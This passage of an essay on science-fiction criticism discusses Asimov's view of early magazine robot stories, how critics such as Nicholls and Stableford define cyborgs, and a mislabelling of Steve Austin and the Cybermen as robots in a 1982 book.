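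Asimov's account may still be partly right. He was describing the magazines of the 1920s, which he read as a boy, and as late as 1934 Harl Vincent's "Rex" had a robot taking over the world. Stableford also noticed far more suspicion of technology outside the magazines than in them. So Asimov did have a fear to respond to, but other magazine writers had begun responding to it before he did.

### Cyborgs and the two wrong labels

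Nicholls writes in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* that even a person with a wooden leg is a very simple cyborg, because walking on the leg requires feedback between the body and the artificial part. Fictional cyborgs have much more extensive alterations. Stableford distinguishes medical cyborgs, whose machinery repairs an injury, from functional cyborgs, whom engineers alter for a particular job. In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), a man is rebuilt to live on Mars. In Cordwainer Smith's "Scanners Live in Vain" (1950), men altered to handle starships learn that a new invention will make them redundant.

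Cyborgs also complicate the First Law, since a robot would have to decide how much of a person surgeons can replace before he stops counting as human. People face a similar problem in Algis Budrys's *Who?* (1958). A medical team from across the border rescues a scientist from a burning laboratory in West Germany and sends him home with much of his body replaced by metal. His superiors cannot tell whether he is the same man or a spy.

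Stableford and Nicholls both knew what a cyborg was. In his thesis, four years before the book, Stableford had discussed Caidin's *Cyborg* and its television version, *The Six Million Dollar Man*, under the heading of cyborgs. Willmetts notes that the book briefly covers Austin as a cyborg further on. The label on page 131 therefore looks like a slip, perhaps by someone who had only the untitled picture to go by. The Cybermen are a slightly harder case, because Nicholls calls them "semi-Robots" in his encyclopedia entry. But he adds that the "cyber" in their name is merely a buzzword for turning people into cyborgs, so he evidently knew that they were part human.

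The distinction matters when we ask whether such a being is possible. Building an intelligent robot requires creating a mind, while the builder of a cyborg starts with a living brain and has to keep it alive, connect it to machinery and find a source of power. By 1982 surgeons had been fitting heart pacemakers for more than twenty years, but nobody could yet build a thinking machine. If *The Science in Science Fiction* had judged Steve Austin by the state of artificial intelligence, it would have made him seem far less plausible than he was. Willmetts does not report that mistake, only the use of the wrong word in two places.
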